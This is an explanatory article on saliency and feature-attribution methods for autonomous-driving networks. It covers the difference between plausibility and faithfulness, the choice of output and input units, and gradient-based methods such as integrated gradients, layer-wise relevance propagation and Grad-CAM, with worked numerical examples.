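# Saliency and feature attribution in autonomous driving, and how agreement with expert judgement is measured

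## What saliency maps show and what experts are asked to judge

Saliency and feature-attribution methods explain a neural network's output by estimating how much each part of the input contributed to it. In autonomous driving, the input is mostly camera images, and the output may be a detected pedestrian, a steering angle or the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. The method gives each region of the image a score, and a heatmap laid over the image shows the scores. Researchers often evaluate these heatmaps against human judgement, using objects that people marked as important, recordings of where drivers looked, or ratings by people who inspected the heatmap.

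Suppose a test car brakes to a stop at a junction where the traffic light is red. An engineer runs an attribution method on the recorded frame in which the braking began and gets a heatmap with a bright spot on the traffic light. She concludes that the model is "looking at the right thing."

In *TuringPAI* (2026), the Foundation Model Team of the Chinese carmaker XPeng computed saliency maps for a driving network during a left turn at night. The maps highlighted the traffic signal and the rear of the SUV ahead, with weaker responses in the dark surroundings. The team called this a qualitative observation and drew no further conclusion. *SparseWAM* (2026) goes further and interprets similar bright spots on traffic lights and lead vehicles as a focus on "planning-critical elements".

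The engineer has claimed both that the map fits what a competent driver would expect, which concerns its *plausibility*, and that the braking depended on the light, which concerns its *faithfulness*. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper is about language processing, but the distinction also applies to images. A heatmap's faithfulness is how correctly it shows what the output depends on. Some papers call faithfulness "fidelity" and plausibility "persuasibility".

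A heatmap can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Suppose a car ahead was also braking in the constructed scene, and the network reacted only to its brake lights. A heatmap highlighting the traffic light would still look right to the engineer, and she would release a car that runs red lights on empty roads. A heatmap highlighting the brake lights would be faithful, but she might find it odd. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome. Its example is a judge who reads an explanation of a model's prediction about reoffending and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

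Plausibility needs only the map and a person. Faithfulness needs an experiment on the network. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, ran one that fits the scene closely: they used an image-editing model to turn green traffic lights red in a recorded frame, held the car's past motion and its route instruction fixed, and ran the network again. The chosen path changed from driving on to a full stop. That is evidence of dependence on the light, at least in that frame, and nobody had to look at a heatmap to get it. (It has its own weak point, which the authors acknowledge: a clumsy edit may change more in the picture than the light.)

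### The kinds of driving model

A driving model here means any neural network that performs all or part of the driving task. Early autonomous cars divided the work among separate modules. The winners of the 2005 and 2007 DARPA driving challenges, for example, had modules for sensing, forecasting, planning and control (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021, *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*). An engineer can trace a fault in such a system to one module, but errors also accumulate as they pass from one module to the next (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024, *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). End-to-end models replace the modules with one network that learns as a whole to turn sensor data into controls or a planned path. They leave far less to inspect between input and output, which is much of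 the reason for wanting heatmaps.

The simplest driving model in the saliency literature is the object detector, which draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each one a class and a confidence score. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained two well-known detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, on 69,400 road images to find cars, trucks, buses, people and riders. A detector makes no driving decisions, so its saliency map can only relate to why it reported, say, a truck in a particular place.

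PilotNet, an end-to-end controller that NVIDIA engineers published in 2016, turned images from a front-facing camera into steering commands. Much of the early saliency work on driving used it. Its successors are mostly planners, which output a path as a series of future positions. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies three planners, UniAD, BridgeAD and GenAD, which each take images from six cameras around the car. Attribution is harder here than in the photo-labelling tasks for which most methods were developed, because the important region may lie in any of the six views and the output is a series of coordinates rather than a classifier's single score.

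Path predictors forecast where *other* road users will go. In a modular car, the predictor sits between the detector and the planner. Its input is often tracked positions and a road map, so its attributions fall on road users and their past movements rather than on pixels. Some end-to-end planners contain a predictor as an internal stage.

The newest kind is the vision-language-action model, which uses a network that handles both images and text to produce driving actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) divides these models into end-to-end designs and dual-system designs, in which a slower reasoning model works alongside a separate fast planner. XPeng's model, which is end-to-end, takes four consecutive frames from seven cameras and outputs 72 positions covering the next six seconds. The company has scheduled it for its production cars.

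Many of these models can also write out reasons for what they do, but this does not make heatmaps redundant, because a written reason can be as plausible and as unfaithful as a heatmap. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) replaced the written reasoning of one such model, AlpaMayo-1.5, with texts that prescribed quite different manoeuvres, including emergency braking and turns to either side. The planned path did not measurably change.

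### What an attribution is

A driving model can be written as a function *f* that takes an input *x* with parts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ (pixels, patches or whole objects). One of its outputs is a number *y* = *f*(*x*). An attribution method gives each part a score *a*ᵢ, meant to measure how much *x*ᵢ contributed to *y*. A saliency map shows these scores as a heatmap over the image. Some methods compute the scores from the network's internal gradients and activations, while others hide parts of the scene and run the network again.

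A saliency map is defined for one output, which readers of heatmaps easily forget. The same frame yields one map for the steering angle, another for the planned speed and another for the detection of the cyclist on the right. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) warns that users may misread a map if they aren't told which output it explains. The problem is worse in driving, because a single control value can combine everything the network has detected. Sauer and colleagues (2018), whose work Zablocki and colleagues review, made this argument and drew separate maps for intermediate outputs such as "red light" and "hazard stop".

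As Zablocki and colleagues point out, a saliency map also shows only *where* the important part of an image is. The bright spot in the engineer's picture marks the traffic light, but she can't tell from it whether the network reacted to the red lamp, to the presence of any signal, or to the dark pole against the sky. To find out, she would have to change something in the scene, as Gagvani and colleagues did.

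A saliency map over the camera image shows nothing about the planner's other inputs. Most planners also receive the car's recent motion and a route instruction, and Gagvani and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did well on recorded driving from past motion alone. They measured how much each input mattered inside their own planner by pairing 9,000 images with three route instructions and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the planner's internal features, and for a further 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The route instruction alone accounted for 26.1% and past motion alone for 24.0%. These percentages describe internal features, not the final path, and they depend on which inputs the researchers chose to combine. But a planner may keep slowing a car because the car was already slowing, and a heatmap over the camera image cannot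 show that.

### Three things called attention

The engineer's phrase "looking at" is ambiguous, and the technical word "attention" is even more so because people use it for the model's internal attention weights, for attributions, and for human gaze.

Attention weights are numbers inside a transformer, the network design behind most current driving models. They set how strongly each element of the computation draws on every other element. They can be averaged and overlaid on the image to make a map, as in *SparseWAM*. But a weight describes one step in a long computation, and a region can receive a large weight at that step while having little effect on the output.

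The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began with language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. A reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed the test. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the substitute weights performed less reliably than the learned ones, so the case against attention as explanation remained unproved.

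Newer driving work gives the sceptics some support. *Discrete-WAM* (2026) reports a driving model with high attention weights on the sky. It interprets the sky as mostly an attention sink, a place where the network puts weight it has no other use for, perhaps with some general information about the scene stored there too. Given only the upper part of the image, the model still produced plausible paths, though worse ones. Yang and colleagues likewise caution that in planners with many components, the internal attention may not match the visual evidence behind the decision. If weights on the sky are not evidence of reliance, it is hard to see why weights on a traffic light should be, so the *SparseWAM* interpretation needs support from outside the attention map.

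A gaze map shows where people looked. An eye tracker records the points, and software blurs them into a map. Liu and colleagues made theirs from people who searched road scenes for vehicles, 49 of them for one set of images and 27 for another. A gaze map can look exactly like a saliency map, with the same colours over the same photograph. Gaze maps have limits too. In *Interpretable Modeling of Driver Attention Shifts with a Vision-Language Model*, Hamid, Akbar and colleagues (2025) note that a gaze heatmap does not explain which object the driver was monitoring or why a shift of gaze mattered.

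The vocabulary can confuse even specialists. In his slides *Explaining vision-based driving models*, Zablocki (2025) introduces attribution with the question "Where does the model look?" and then warns that the maps are not always faithful to the model. In vision science, "saliency" often means whatever catches the human eye, and *SparseWAM* uses it in that sense for a roadside billboard. Below, "saliency map" always refers to a description of the model, and "gaze map" to a record of where people looked.

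### Who wants the maps, and for what

Different audiences need different things from a heatmap. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) sorts them into three groups: end users and the public, technical staff, and regulators and insurers.

Developers want saliency maps to help them find faults. When NVIDIA's engineers drew maps for PilotNet in 2017, the maps highlighted lane markings, road edges and surrounding cars, which the engineers took as a sign that the network had learned sensible cues. In 2019, Mohseni and colleagues trained a second network to predict PilotNet's errors, and it did better with saliency maps as input than with the raw images. Yang and colleagues have since tried something similar on modern planners. Using three summary statistics of each map, such as how concentrated the attributions are, they distinguished planned paths that would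 hit an obstacle from paths that would not, with a score of 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The maps evidently carry information about failure, which is useful whether or not anyone finds them convincing.

Before a car goes on sale, safety assessors have to argue that its risks are acceptable. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) concluded from a systematic review that explanation methods are essential to meeting the requirements for safe and trustworthy AI in driving. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) are much less positive about heatmaps. They derived 19 criteria from four safety publications and checked whether each explanation method's output could satisfy them even in principle. Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, satisfied 2, partly satisfied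 3 and failed 14. SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the input features, satisfied 4, partly satisfied 6 and failed 9.

These methods produce heatmaps or ranked lists, neither of which shows the causal chain that a standard such as ISO/PAS 8800 describes, from a triggering condition through an error to a hazard. The count depends on a strict reading of "causal" in the standards, as the authors acknowledge, and heatmaps would fare better under a looser one. But even a perfectly faithful heatmap would supply only part of a safety case.

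The standard example for accident investigators is the "Molly problem", which Omeiza and colleagues take from the International Telecommunication Union. A girl named Molly is crossing a road alone when an unoccupied self-driving car hits her, and there are no witnesses. Investigators need to learn what the car detected and what it acted on. A saliency map's plausibility doesn't help them, because a convincing but wrong map could misdirect the inquiry and perhaps the blame.

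Kuznietsov and colleagues cite a survey in which 68% of US drivers were wary of autonomous vehicles, and a display that shows what the car is reacting to might reassure passengers. The research that Zablocki and colleagues gathered suggests that such explanations should be short and come before the car acts, and that too much information makes people anxious. Their overview lists "persuasive explanations" among the types that suit end users. Reassuring passengers is the one use where plausibility looks like a goal in its own right. It is risky because passengers' trust should match what the car can do, and a pleasing heatmap over a badly flawed model makes them trust it too much.

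### Why people stand in for an answer key

Researchers can score an object detector by comparing its output with boxes that people have drawn around every car in the test images. Nobody can label what a trained network relied on in the same way. Its builders can read all of its millions of parameters, but these don't by themselves show why it made a decision. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that because no one can observe the decision process directly, researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results vary with the task and the model.

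Different saliency methods give different maps for the same decision, and Zablocki and colleagues saw no obvious way to tell which is correct. Good predictions do not show which explanation is correct. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained several vision networks to predict how authentic people would judge an image to be, then used three methods to produce saliency maps for them. The networks predicted the ratings well, but the maps failed to identify the cues behind the judgements.

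The question of what a driving model relied on can have more than one right answer. In the junction scene, the red light, the braking car ahead and the stop line might each have been enough to stop the car. Hiding any one of them would then change nothing, which would suggest that none of them mattered. To deal with this, Yang and colleagues score a region on whether it suffices by itself to reproduce the path and whether the path changes without it, but the weight given to each is their own choice. Researchers can build artificial images in which they know the cause of the output in advance, but they can't know it in advance for real traffic.

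Human judgement is comparatively easy to collect, since most drivers can point to what matters at a junction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights match those marked by people, or by asking people directly. Liu and colleagues describe the same practice with gaze maps and say it assumes that an explanation is good if it correlates with where people direct their attention in the task.

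Agreement with experts is a reasonable measure of plausibility, but using it to measure faithfulness assumes that the network uses the same cues as people, which is what the engineer wanted to find out. Driving models can learn to act on spurious correlations, cues that happened to accompany the right action in the training data. A faithful map of such a model would look wrong to an expert and score poorly. Zablocki and colleagues saw the same danger in the choice of methods, because a field that lets people pick the best maps may end up with the most persuasive ones.

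## Choosing the driving output and the parts of the input to score

To explain why a car braked at a junction using an attribution method, an engineer must first choose which number *y* to explain and which parts of the input, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, to score for their contribution to it. These choices also determine what to ask the expert. If the heatmap explains the planned speed but the expert marked what matters for steering, agreement between them means little.

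### Which number the map explains

Driving models produce many kinds of output. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists steering and throttle, waypoints, whole paths, distributions over paths, and discrete action tokens.

*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) describes how a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of interest, then classifies each one and adjusts its box. To explain why the detector reported a truck, a researcher can use the box's "truck" score, but that score doesn't reflect where the box is. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) designed a similarity score that covers both class and position. Their method, D-RISE, hides random parts of the image, runs the detector again and finds the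 new detection most similar to the original. According to the review *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), the similarity score combines the overlap of the two boxes, the similarity of their class probabilities and, if available, the detector's confidence that the box contains any object.

Small changes in how this number is calculated change what the attribution measures. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) drops the class term because YOLOv8, the detector it studies, does not output the full class probabilities without modification. If hiding a region makes YOLOv8 label the truck as a bus, the remaining terms may not reflect that change.

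A steering angle is already a single number, but it needs a reference value. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, point out that a classifier has a natural zero, the boundary between yes and no, whereas a measured quantity has none. Many methods assume zero without stating it. For a linear model with weights *w*ᵢ and a reference input *x̃*, the contribution of part *i* is

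*R*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x̃*ᵢ),

and the contributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x̃*), in degrees. Suppose a bend alone calls for 10 degrees and the model steers 12 because of a parked van. Measured from zero, the lane markings get most of the credit. Measured from 10 degrees, the van gets it.

Steering contributions also have a sign. If the van pushes the angle 5 degrees to the left and an oncoming car pushes it 4 degrees to the right, the net effect is only 1 degree to the left, though both vehicles affect the steering. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for attribution methods, uses absolute values for numeric outputs because opposite contributions can offset each other. A heatmap of absolute values shows both vehicles but not that they push the angle in opposite directions.

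NVIDIA's engineers tested how their early PilotNet maps related to steering in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017). When they shifted only the salient pixels sideways, the steering angle changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. The result covers only steering, and a map of what controls a car's speed could look quite different.

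Some models choose among discrete actions such as "may accelerate", "brake" and "steer left". Each action has a score, so methods made for photo classifiers apply directly. Letzgus and colleagues note that it is convenient to explain this raw score, which is the evidence for a class, rather than the probability computed from it. When actions compete, the probability of "may accelerate" can rise only because the score for "brake" fell. "May accelerate" is also awkward to ask an expert about, because the best reason for it is often an empty road, which has no object to mark.

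### "Brake" and "brake rather than steer"

Someone who asks about an action often has an unstated alternative in mind. In the constructed example below, a pedestrian steps into the lane while a car approaches in the next lane. The numbers are contributions to each action's score.

| Part of the scene | "Brake" | "Steer" | "Brake rather than steer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead | +3 | +3 | 0 |
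| Oncoming car | +0.5 | −2 | +2.5 |

The last column shows how much each part of the input contributes to the difference between the two action scores. The pedestrian is the main reason to brake, but she is an equally good reason to steer, so her contributions cancel. The difference comes from the oncoming car. An expert who marked the pedestrian would agree with the first map and disagree with the last, even though both maps could be correct.

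*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) produced such contrasts with Grad-CAM. For a no-right-turn sign contrasted with a similar sign, the heatmap moved to where the bottom part of the arrow was missing. The method also works for numeric outputs. When a network rated the quality of a distorted photograph at 0.58, the map for "why not 0.75?" marked the lighthouse, and the map for "why not 1?" added the cliff and parts of the sky.

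*CASE* (2025) builds on earlier findings that many saliency methods give overlapping maps for different classes. It takes the gradient of the chosen class and removes whatever is shared with the classes that the network most often confuses with it. An engineer can quickly check for this overlap by drawing the maps for "brake" and "steer" side by side. If they look the same, the "brake" map is not evidence about braking in particular.

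### Turning a path into one number

A planned path has many values (XPeng's model outputs 72 positions), and a researcher has to reduce them to one, for example by picking a single property of the path. Gagvani and colleagues tracked sideways displacement, curvature and braking when they altered their planner's internal features, and each could serve as *y*. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes a planner for the CARLA driving simulator that outputs evenly spaced points for where to drive and timed waypoints for how fast, so a map can explain either output alone.

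The other way is to measure how far the path moves when part of the input changes. If *P*(*x*) is the path for the original frame and *P*(*x*′) the path for the altered frame, the number is

*d* = ‖*P*(*x*′) − *P*(*x*)‖₂,

the square root of the summed squared differences between the two paths' coordinates. Yang and colleagues use this distance. Suppose the original path takes the car 4, 6 and 6 metres forward after one, two and three seconds, because it stops for the red light. With the light hidden, the path runs to 5, 10 and 15 metres. The differences are 1, 4 and 9 metres, so *d* = √(1 + 16 + 81) ≈ 9.9.

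Distance takes the whole path into account, but the last point supplies 81 of the 98 under the square root, so the result depends mostly on where the car ends up. Distance also ignores direction, so sideways shifts of 1, 4 and 9 metres would give the same 9.9. For the original frame, the distance is zero, its minimum, so a gradient taken there is not useful. Distance therefore suits methods that hide parts of the scene and rerun the planner.

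Researchers can also explain how good an output was. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) distinguished between explaining a model's prediction, its uncertainty and its performance, and chose performance. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) did the same for newer path predictors. They scored each surrounding road user by how much it improved the prediction, and found that many road users made it worse. For one predictor, QEANet, the average error of the best of ten predicted paths was 1.05 metres with all road users present, 1.12 with none, and 0.96 with only the helpful ones.

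A road user with a bad score here may have influenced the prediction strongly but made it worse, so these scores are hard to compare with an expert's opinion about which road users matter. When Jost and colleagues compared them with human labels, the road users labelled as relevant were only slightly more likely to be helpful. Copies of QEANet trained from different random starting points also agreed about which road users helped only slightly more than chance would predict, so no single human reference could have matched them all.

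### Which parts receive the scores

Scoring individual pixels makes the fewest assumptions about what matters and can reveal a cue that nobody thought of, such as a shadow. But an image does not explicitly express any concepts, as Zablocki and colleagues note. It also has too many pixels for some methods. Exact Shapley values, which average the effect of one part of the input over all combinations of the others, become infeasible for most problems beyond 15 or 20 parts, according to Letzgus and colleagues.

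Superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour, reduce the number of parts to score. Yang and colleagues divide all six camera images into superpixels and rank them in one list. The patches cover kerbs and road markings as well as vehicles, and the method needs no object detection first. Their borders follow colour, though, so one patch may join a dark car to its shadow.

Some questions only need scores for much larger parts of the input. Yang and colleagues also add up the scores within each camera, which shows whether a planner relies heavily on one camera. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) sums saliency over the left, centre and right of the image. A steering model trained on right-hand traffic had 32.5% of its saliency on the right and 25.3% on the left. Among the models compared for left-hand driving, the one with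 the most extreme shift had about 75% on the left. It steered poorly, even though the shift was in the hoped-for direction.

Motion is visible only across several frames, so when a model takes a clip as input, the earlier frames need scores too. In *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019), the salient regions of such a model changed from frame to frame. An expert who sees only the last frame cannot tell that the car ahead has been slowing for two seconds, and may mark something other than that car.

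*Scene-Aware Explainable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction* (2024) scores the inputs to a path predictor, including neighbouring road users, traffic signs, the map and the past path of the road user being predicted. In 2021 Makansi and colleagues found that predictors on the standard datasets relied on that past path and ignored the neighbours. Jost and colleagues have since found that neighbours do influence newer models, but that their helpful and harmful effects nearly cancel out.

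### Why experts prefer objects

A driving instructor can judge that a cyclist matters more than a parked van, but can't rank individual pixels. To compare the instructor's ranking with a pixel map, a researcher has to convert pixel scores into object scores, and the conversion rule can determine the result. Suppose a truck covers 40,000 pixels with a score of 0.01 each and a traffic light covers 100 pixels with a score of 1 each. The truck ranks higher by total score (400 against 100), but the light ranks higher by average. Scoring whole objects from the start avoids this conversion.

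Anything missing from the list of objects gets no score, which can matter a lot. *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022), the predecessor of PlanT 2.0, is an example. Its planner takes objects as input instead of images. Each vehicle is represented by its speed, two coordinates, orientation, width and length. Stretches of the route use the same format, with their order in place of speed. A transformer combines information from all of them into one summary element, from which the model computes the path. A vehicle's score is the sum, over all layers and heads, of the attention weights from the summary element to that vehicle.

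These scores take only one run of the model, but they are attention weights, with the weaknesses discussed above. They also relate to the whole path, so they cannot separate braking from steering. The traffic light has no score because it enters the model after the attention step, as a single red-or-green value. At the engineer's junction, PlanT could stop for the red light while its scores ranked only the nearby vehicles. In PlanT 2.0, Gerstenecker and colleagues represented traffic lights and stop signs as objects.

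Renz and colleagues tested PlanT's ranking of vehicles on the rule-based driving program that PlanT had learned to imitate. When the program could see only the vehicle PlanT scored highest, it kept 96.8% of its usual driving score, compared with 29.1% when it could see only the nearest vehicle. The researchers also ranked vehicles using PlanCNN, a planner that takes a bird's-eye picture, by removing one vehicle at a time and measuring how far the path moved. With that ranking, the program kept 82.8% of its score. So PlanT's top choice is usually the vehicle that a competent driver has to react to. However, the test measures agreement with an expert program, and PlanT's own path may still have depended on something else.

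How finely the input is divided into objects also matters. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones from a construction site but left the warning sign, PlanT 2.0 failed to react because it relied on the cones and ignored the sign. An expert would have approved of a map that scored the construction site as one object, even though such a map would have hidden this problem.

Scoring an object's properties can explain more than scoring the object as a whole. In one scene, PlanT ranked a distant vehicle highest, ahead of two nearer ones that were driving away fast. Speed is the likely reason, but a score per vehicle cannot confirm it. Properties are harder to remove than objects, though, because setting a car's speed to zero turns it into a parked car, which changes the scene. The vehicle's own state should also be scored. When Gerstenecker and colleagues turned the simulated car by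 10 to 15 degrees in front of an obstacle, with oncoming traffic blocking the way round, the model abruptly planned to drive on at normal speed. An expert marking objects in a photograph would not have named the car's own heading as the cause.

### XAI-Interpreter: two outputs in one explanation

In *XAI-Interpreter*, Ünal, Öksüz and colleagues (2025) at the engineering company AVL Türkiye combine an image heatmap with object scores. They tested their module in CARLA. For the heatmap, they apply Grad-CAM to a Faster R-CNN detector that receives images from the car's front and rear cameras. They call this part "Learned Attention Weights", although Grad-CAM uses gradients and activations, and they say the heatmaps show which regions affect the model's decisions.

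But these heatmaps come from a detector, so they can only explain why Faster R-CNN detected, say, a car ahead, not why the vehicle acted as it did. The same image would give the same heatmap whether the vehicle then braked, changed lanes or drove on.

Ünal and colleagues compared three versions of the detector with different backbones, the networks that extract features from the image. ResNet-101 reached 98.31% accuracy with an average confidence of 99.74%, but it was slow. ResNet-50 reached 96.42% accuracy with 92.85% confidence. MobileNetV3 Large reached 87.14% accuracy with 69.47% confidence, and its heatmaps were more scattered. The team chose ResNet-50 for its speed and its "high level of explainability", although the accuracy and confidence figures measure detection, not explainability.

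The object scores come closer to explaining the vehicle's action because they come from PlanT, which plans a path. Each nearby vehicle receives a score between 0 and 1. In the module's design, however, these scores go to a separate planner that decides when to yield or change lanes. The scores therefore explain PlanT's path, but explain the vehicle's action only to the extent that the separate planner follows PlanT.

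Ünal and colleagues write that the scores were "consistent with the expected attention values" in lane keeping, lane changing and speed control. They give no agreement score and do not explain who set the expected values or how. In the lane-keeping example, nearby vehicles in adjacent lanes have high scores and distant vehicles have lower ones. Distance alone would produce much the same sensible-looking pattern, and ranking by distance did very badly in the test by Renz and colleagues. A better check would use scenes where the nearest vehicle is not the one that matters, and have drivers rank the vehicles before seeing the scores.

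## Computing maps from gradients and activations

An engineer with access to the inside of a trained network can compute attributions from its activations and gradients. Activations are the values that the network's units produce for a particular image. Gradients measure how fast the chosen output *y* would change if one of those values, or one pixel, changed slightly. Both take little computation to obtain, because the network computes its activations on every run (a forward pass), and the software that trained it can compute all the gradients of *y* in one sweep back from the output to the image (a backward pass).

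The methods combine gradients and activations differently, and the choice of method matters a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

### The plain gradient

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself:

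*a*ᵢ = ∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ.

The engineer runs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass from *y* to the pixels, then usually plots the absolute values of the resulting gradients.

The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the score. For example, the score for "brake" might rise from 0 to 8 as the red lamp in the image brightens from black to half brightness, then stay at 8 however bright the lamp gets. When the lamp is fully lit, a slight change in its brightness doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero and the map is dark at the traffic light, even though the score would be 0 without the lamp. This is called saturation. A gradient can also be large where the contribution is small, as Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) point out in *VisualBackProp*.

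Plain gradient maps also tend to look grainy. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their gradients. Another variant multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, but the saturated lamp still scores zero because its gradient is zero.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by starting from a baseline image *x̃*, often plain black, and fading in the real image. The attribution is

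*a*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x̃*ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x̃* + *t*(*x* − *x̃*))/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*.

In practice, the engineer computes the gradient at a few dozen stages of the fade, averages the results and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline. In the lamp example, with brightness running from 0 to 1, the gradient is 16 during the first half of the fade and 0 during the second. The average is 8 and the brightness changes by 1, so the lamp gets the full 8 points.

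The scores should add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x̃*), a property called completeness. If they don't, the engineer has used too few stages. This check is useful for the arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the baseline was sensible. Each stage needs its own forward and backward pass, so the method takes tens of times as much computation as a plain gradient.

With a black baseline, *x*ᵢ − *x̃*ᵢ is zero wherever a pixel is already black, so that pixel scores zero however much it affects the network's output. Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*, call this flaw fatal for driving because black cars and black clothing are common. A white baseline would cause the same problem for white objects, such as white vans.

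The fade can also mislead because half-faded street scenes look unlike anything in the training data, and the network may have steep gradients there in parts of the image that have no bearing on the real decision. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution*, found that the straight fade gave scores to regions that did not contribute. They instead switched pixels from baseline to final value in groups, using a second network to divide the scene into objects so that each object's pixels stayed together. They needed 30 sample points and ten path segments for the scores to roughly add up.

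Shi and colleagues tested a model that chose among driving actions on BDD-OIA, a set of roughly 20,000 street images labelled by people with the actions open to the driver. In one scene where the model chose to go forward, the attributions highlighted a green reflection on a building. When the researchers pasted red circles into the front view, 27.6% of the model's decisions across the validation images were wrong. Evidently the model reacted to colour and shape even without an actual traffic light. The experiment tested this general weakness but not the effect of the green reflection itself.

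In *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions*, Shi, Li and colleagues also reconsider the baseline. For a photo classifier with a thousand classes, a good baseline brings the score for the chosen class down to about zero. They argue that this is the wrong target for a lane-change model with only three options, because any probability below one third already means a different decision. They instead look for a nearby baseline that lowers the chosen action's probability to 0.3, so that the map comes closer to explaining why the model chose that action over the others.

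### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the output as a quantity to hand back through the network. The output unit starts with relevance *y*. Each unit *j* then divides its relevance *R*ⱼ among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ *h*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / (*s*ⱼ + ε) · *R*ⱼ,

where *h*ᵢ is the activation of unit *i*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to *j*, and *s*ⱼ is the sum of everything that *j* received. If a unit with relevance 6 received 2 from one neighbour and 1 from another, they get 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, and the shares that arrive at the pixels form the map.

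The constant ε limits the size of the shares when inputs nearly cancel. Suppose the unit received +3 and −2 and has a relevance of 6 to distribute. Without ε, the inputs sum to 1 and the shares are 18 and −12, both much larger in magnitude than 6. With ε = 1, the shares shrink to 9 and −6, but half of the relevance is lost. Different types of layer also need different rules. Shi and colleagues could not get reasonable maps from the default rules on their BDD-OIA model, so they switched to a variant from medical imaging.

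Computing a map takes one forward pass and one backward pass using these rules. Bojarski and colleagues measured an average of 24.6 milliseconds per map on a laptop graphics card. The rules do not always offer much over simpler methods. Sarpong and Commey note that the ε rule gives the same result as gradient times input in networks that use the common ReLU activation (which sets negative values to zero) and have no bias terms.

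### Grad-CAM, and how detectors lose the object

Grad-CAM works on a grid deep inside the network. In a convolutional network, each layer produces many channels, and each channel is a small map of where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer, with channels *A*ₖ, and computes one weight per channel by averaging the gradient over all *Z* positions *p*:

*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σₚ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*p*).

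The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

*S*(*p*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ(*p*)).

The engineer then enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph. The method needs only one forward pass and a short backward pass, which partly explains its popularity. However, the map is coarse: if each cell of the grid covers 8 × 8 pixels, a distant traffic light may not fill one cell, and the smooth blob on the enlarged map hides how little detail the grid had.

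Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all positions, which discards information about position when the model is an object detector. A detector's score for one box depends mainly on the activations around that box, so its gradients vary across the image. By contrast, many photo classifiers average each channel over the whole image before they compute a class score, so each channel's gradient is the same at every position and Grad-CAM's averaging loses nothing.

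Suppose a scene contains two cars, and one channel responds to wheels with an activation of 1 at each car. An engineer wants to explain why the detector reported the left car. The gradient is 4 at the left car and 0 at the right car, because the right car's wheels have no effect on the left car's box. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over these two positions to get 2, so it gives both cars a score of 2. The engineer would see both cars highlighted and could easily conclude that the detector had used the right car as context for the left.

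Liu and colleagues removed the averaging. Their FullGrad-CAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position:

*S*(*p*) = max(0, Σₖ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*p*) · *A*ₖ(*p*)).

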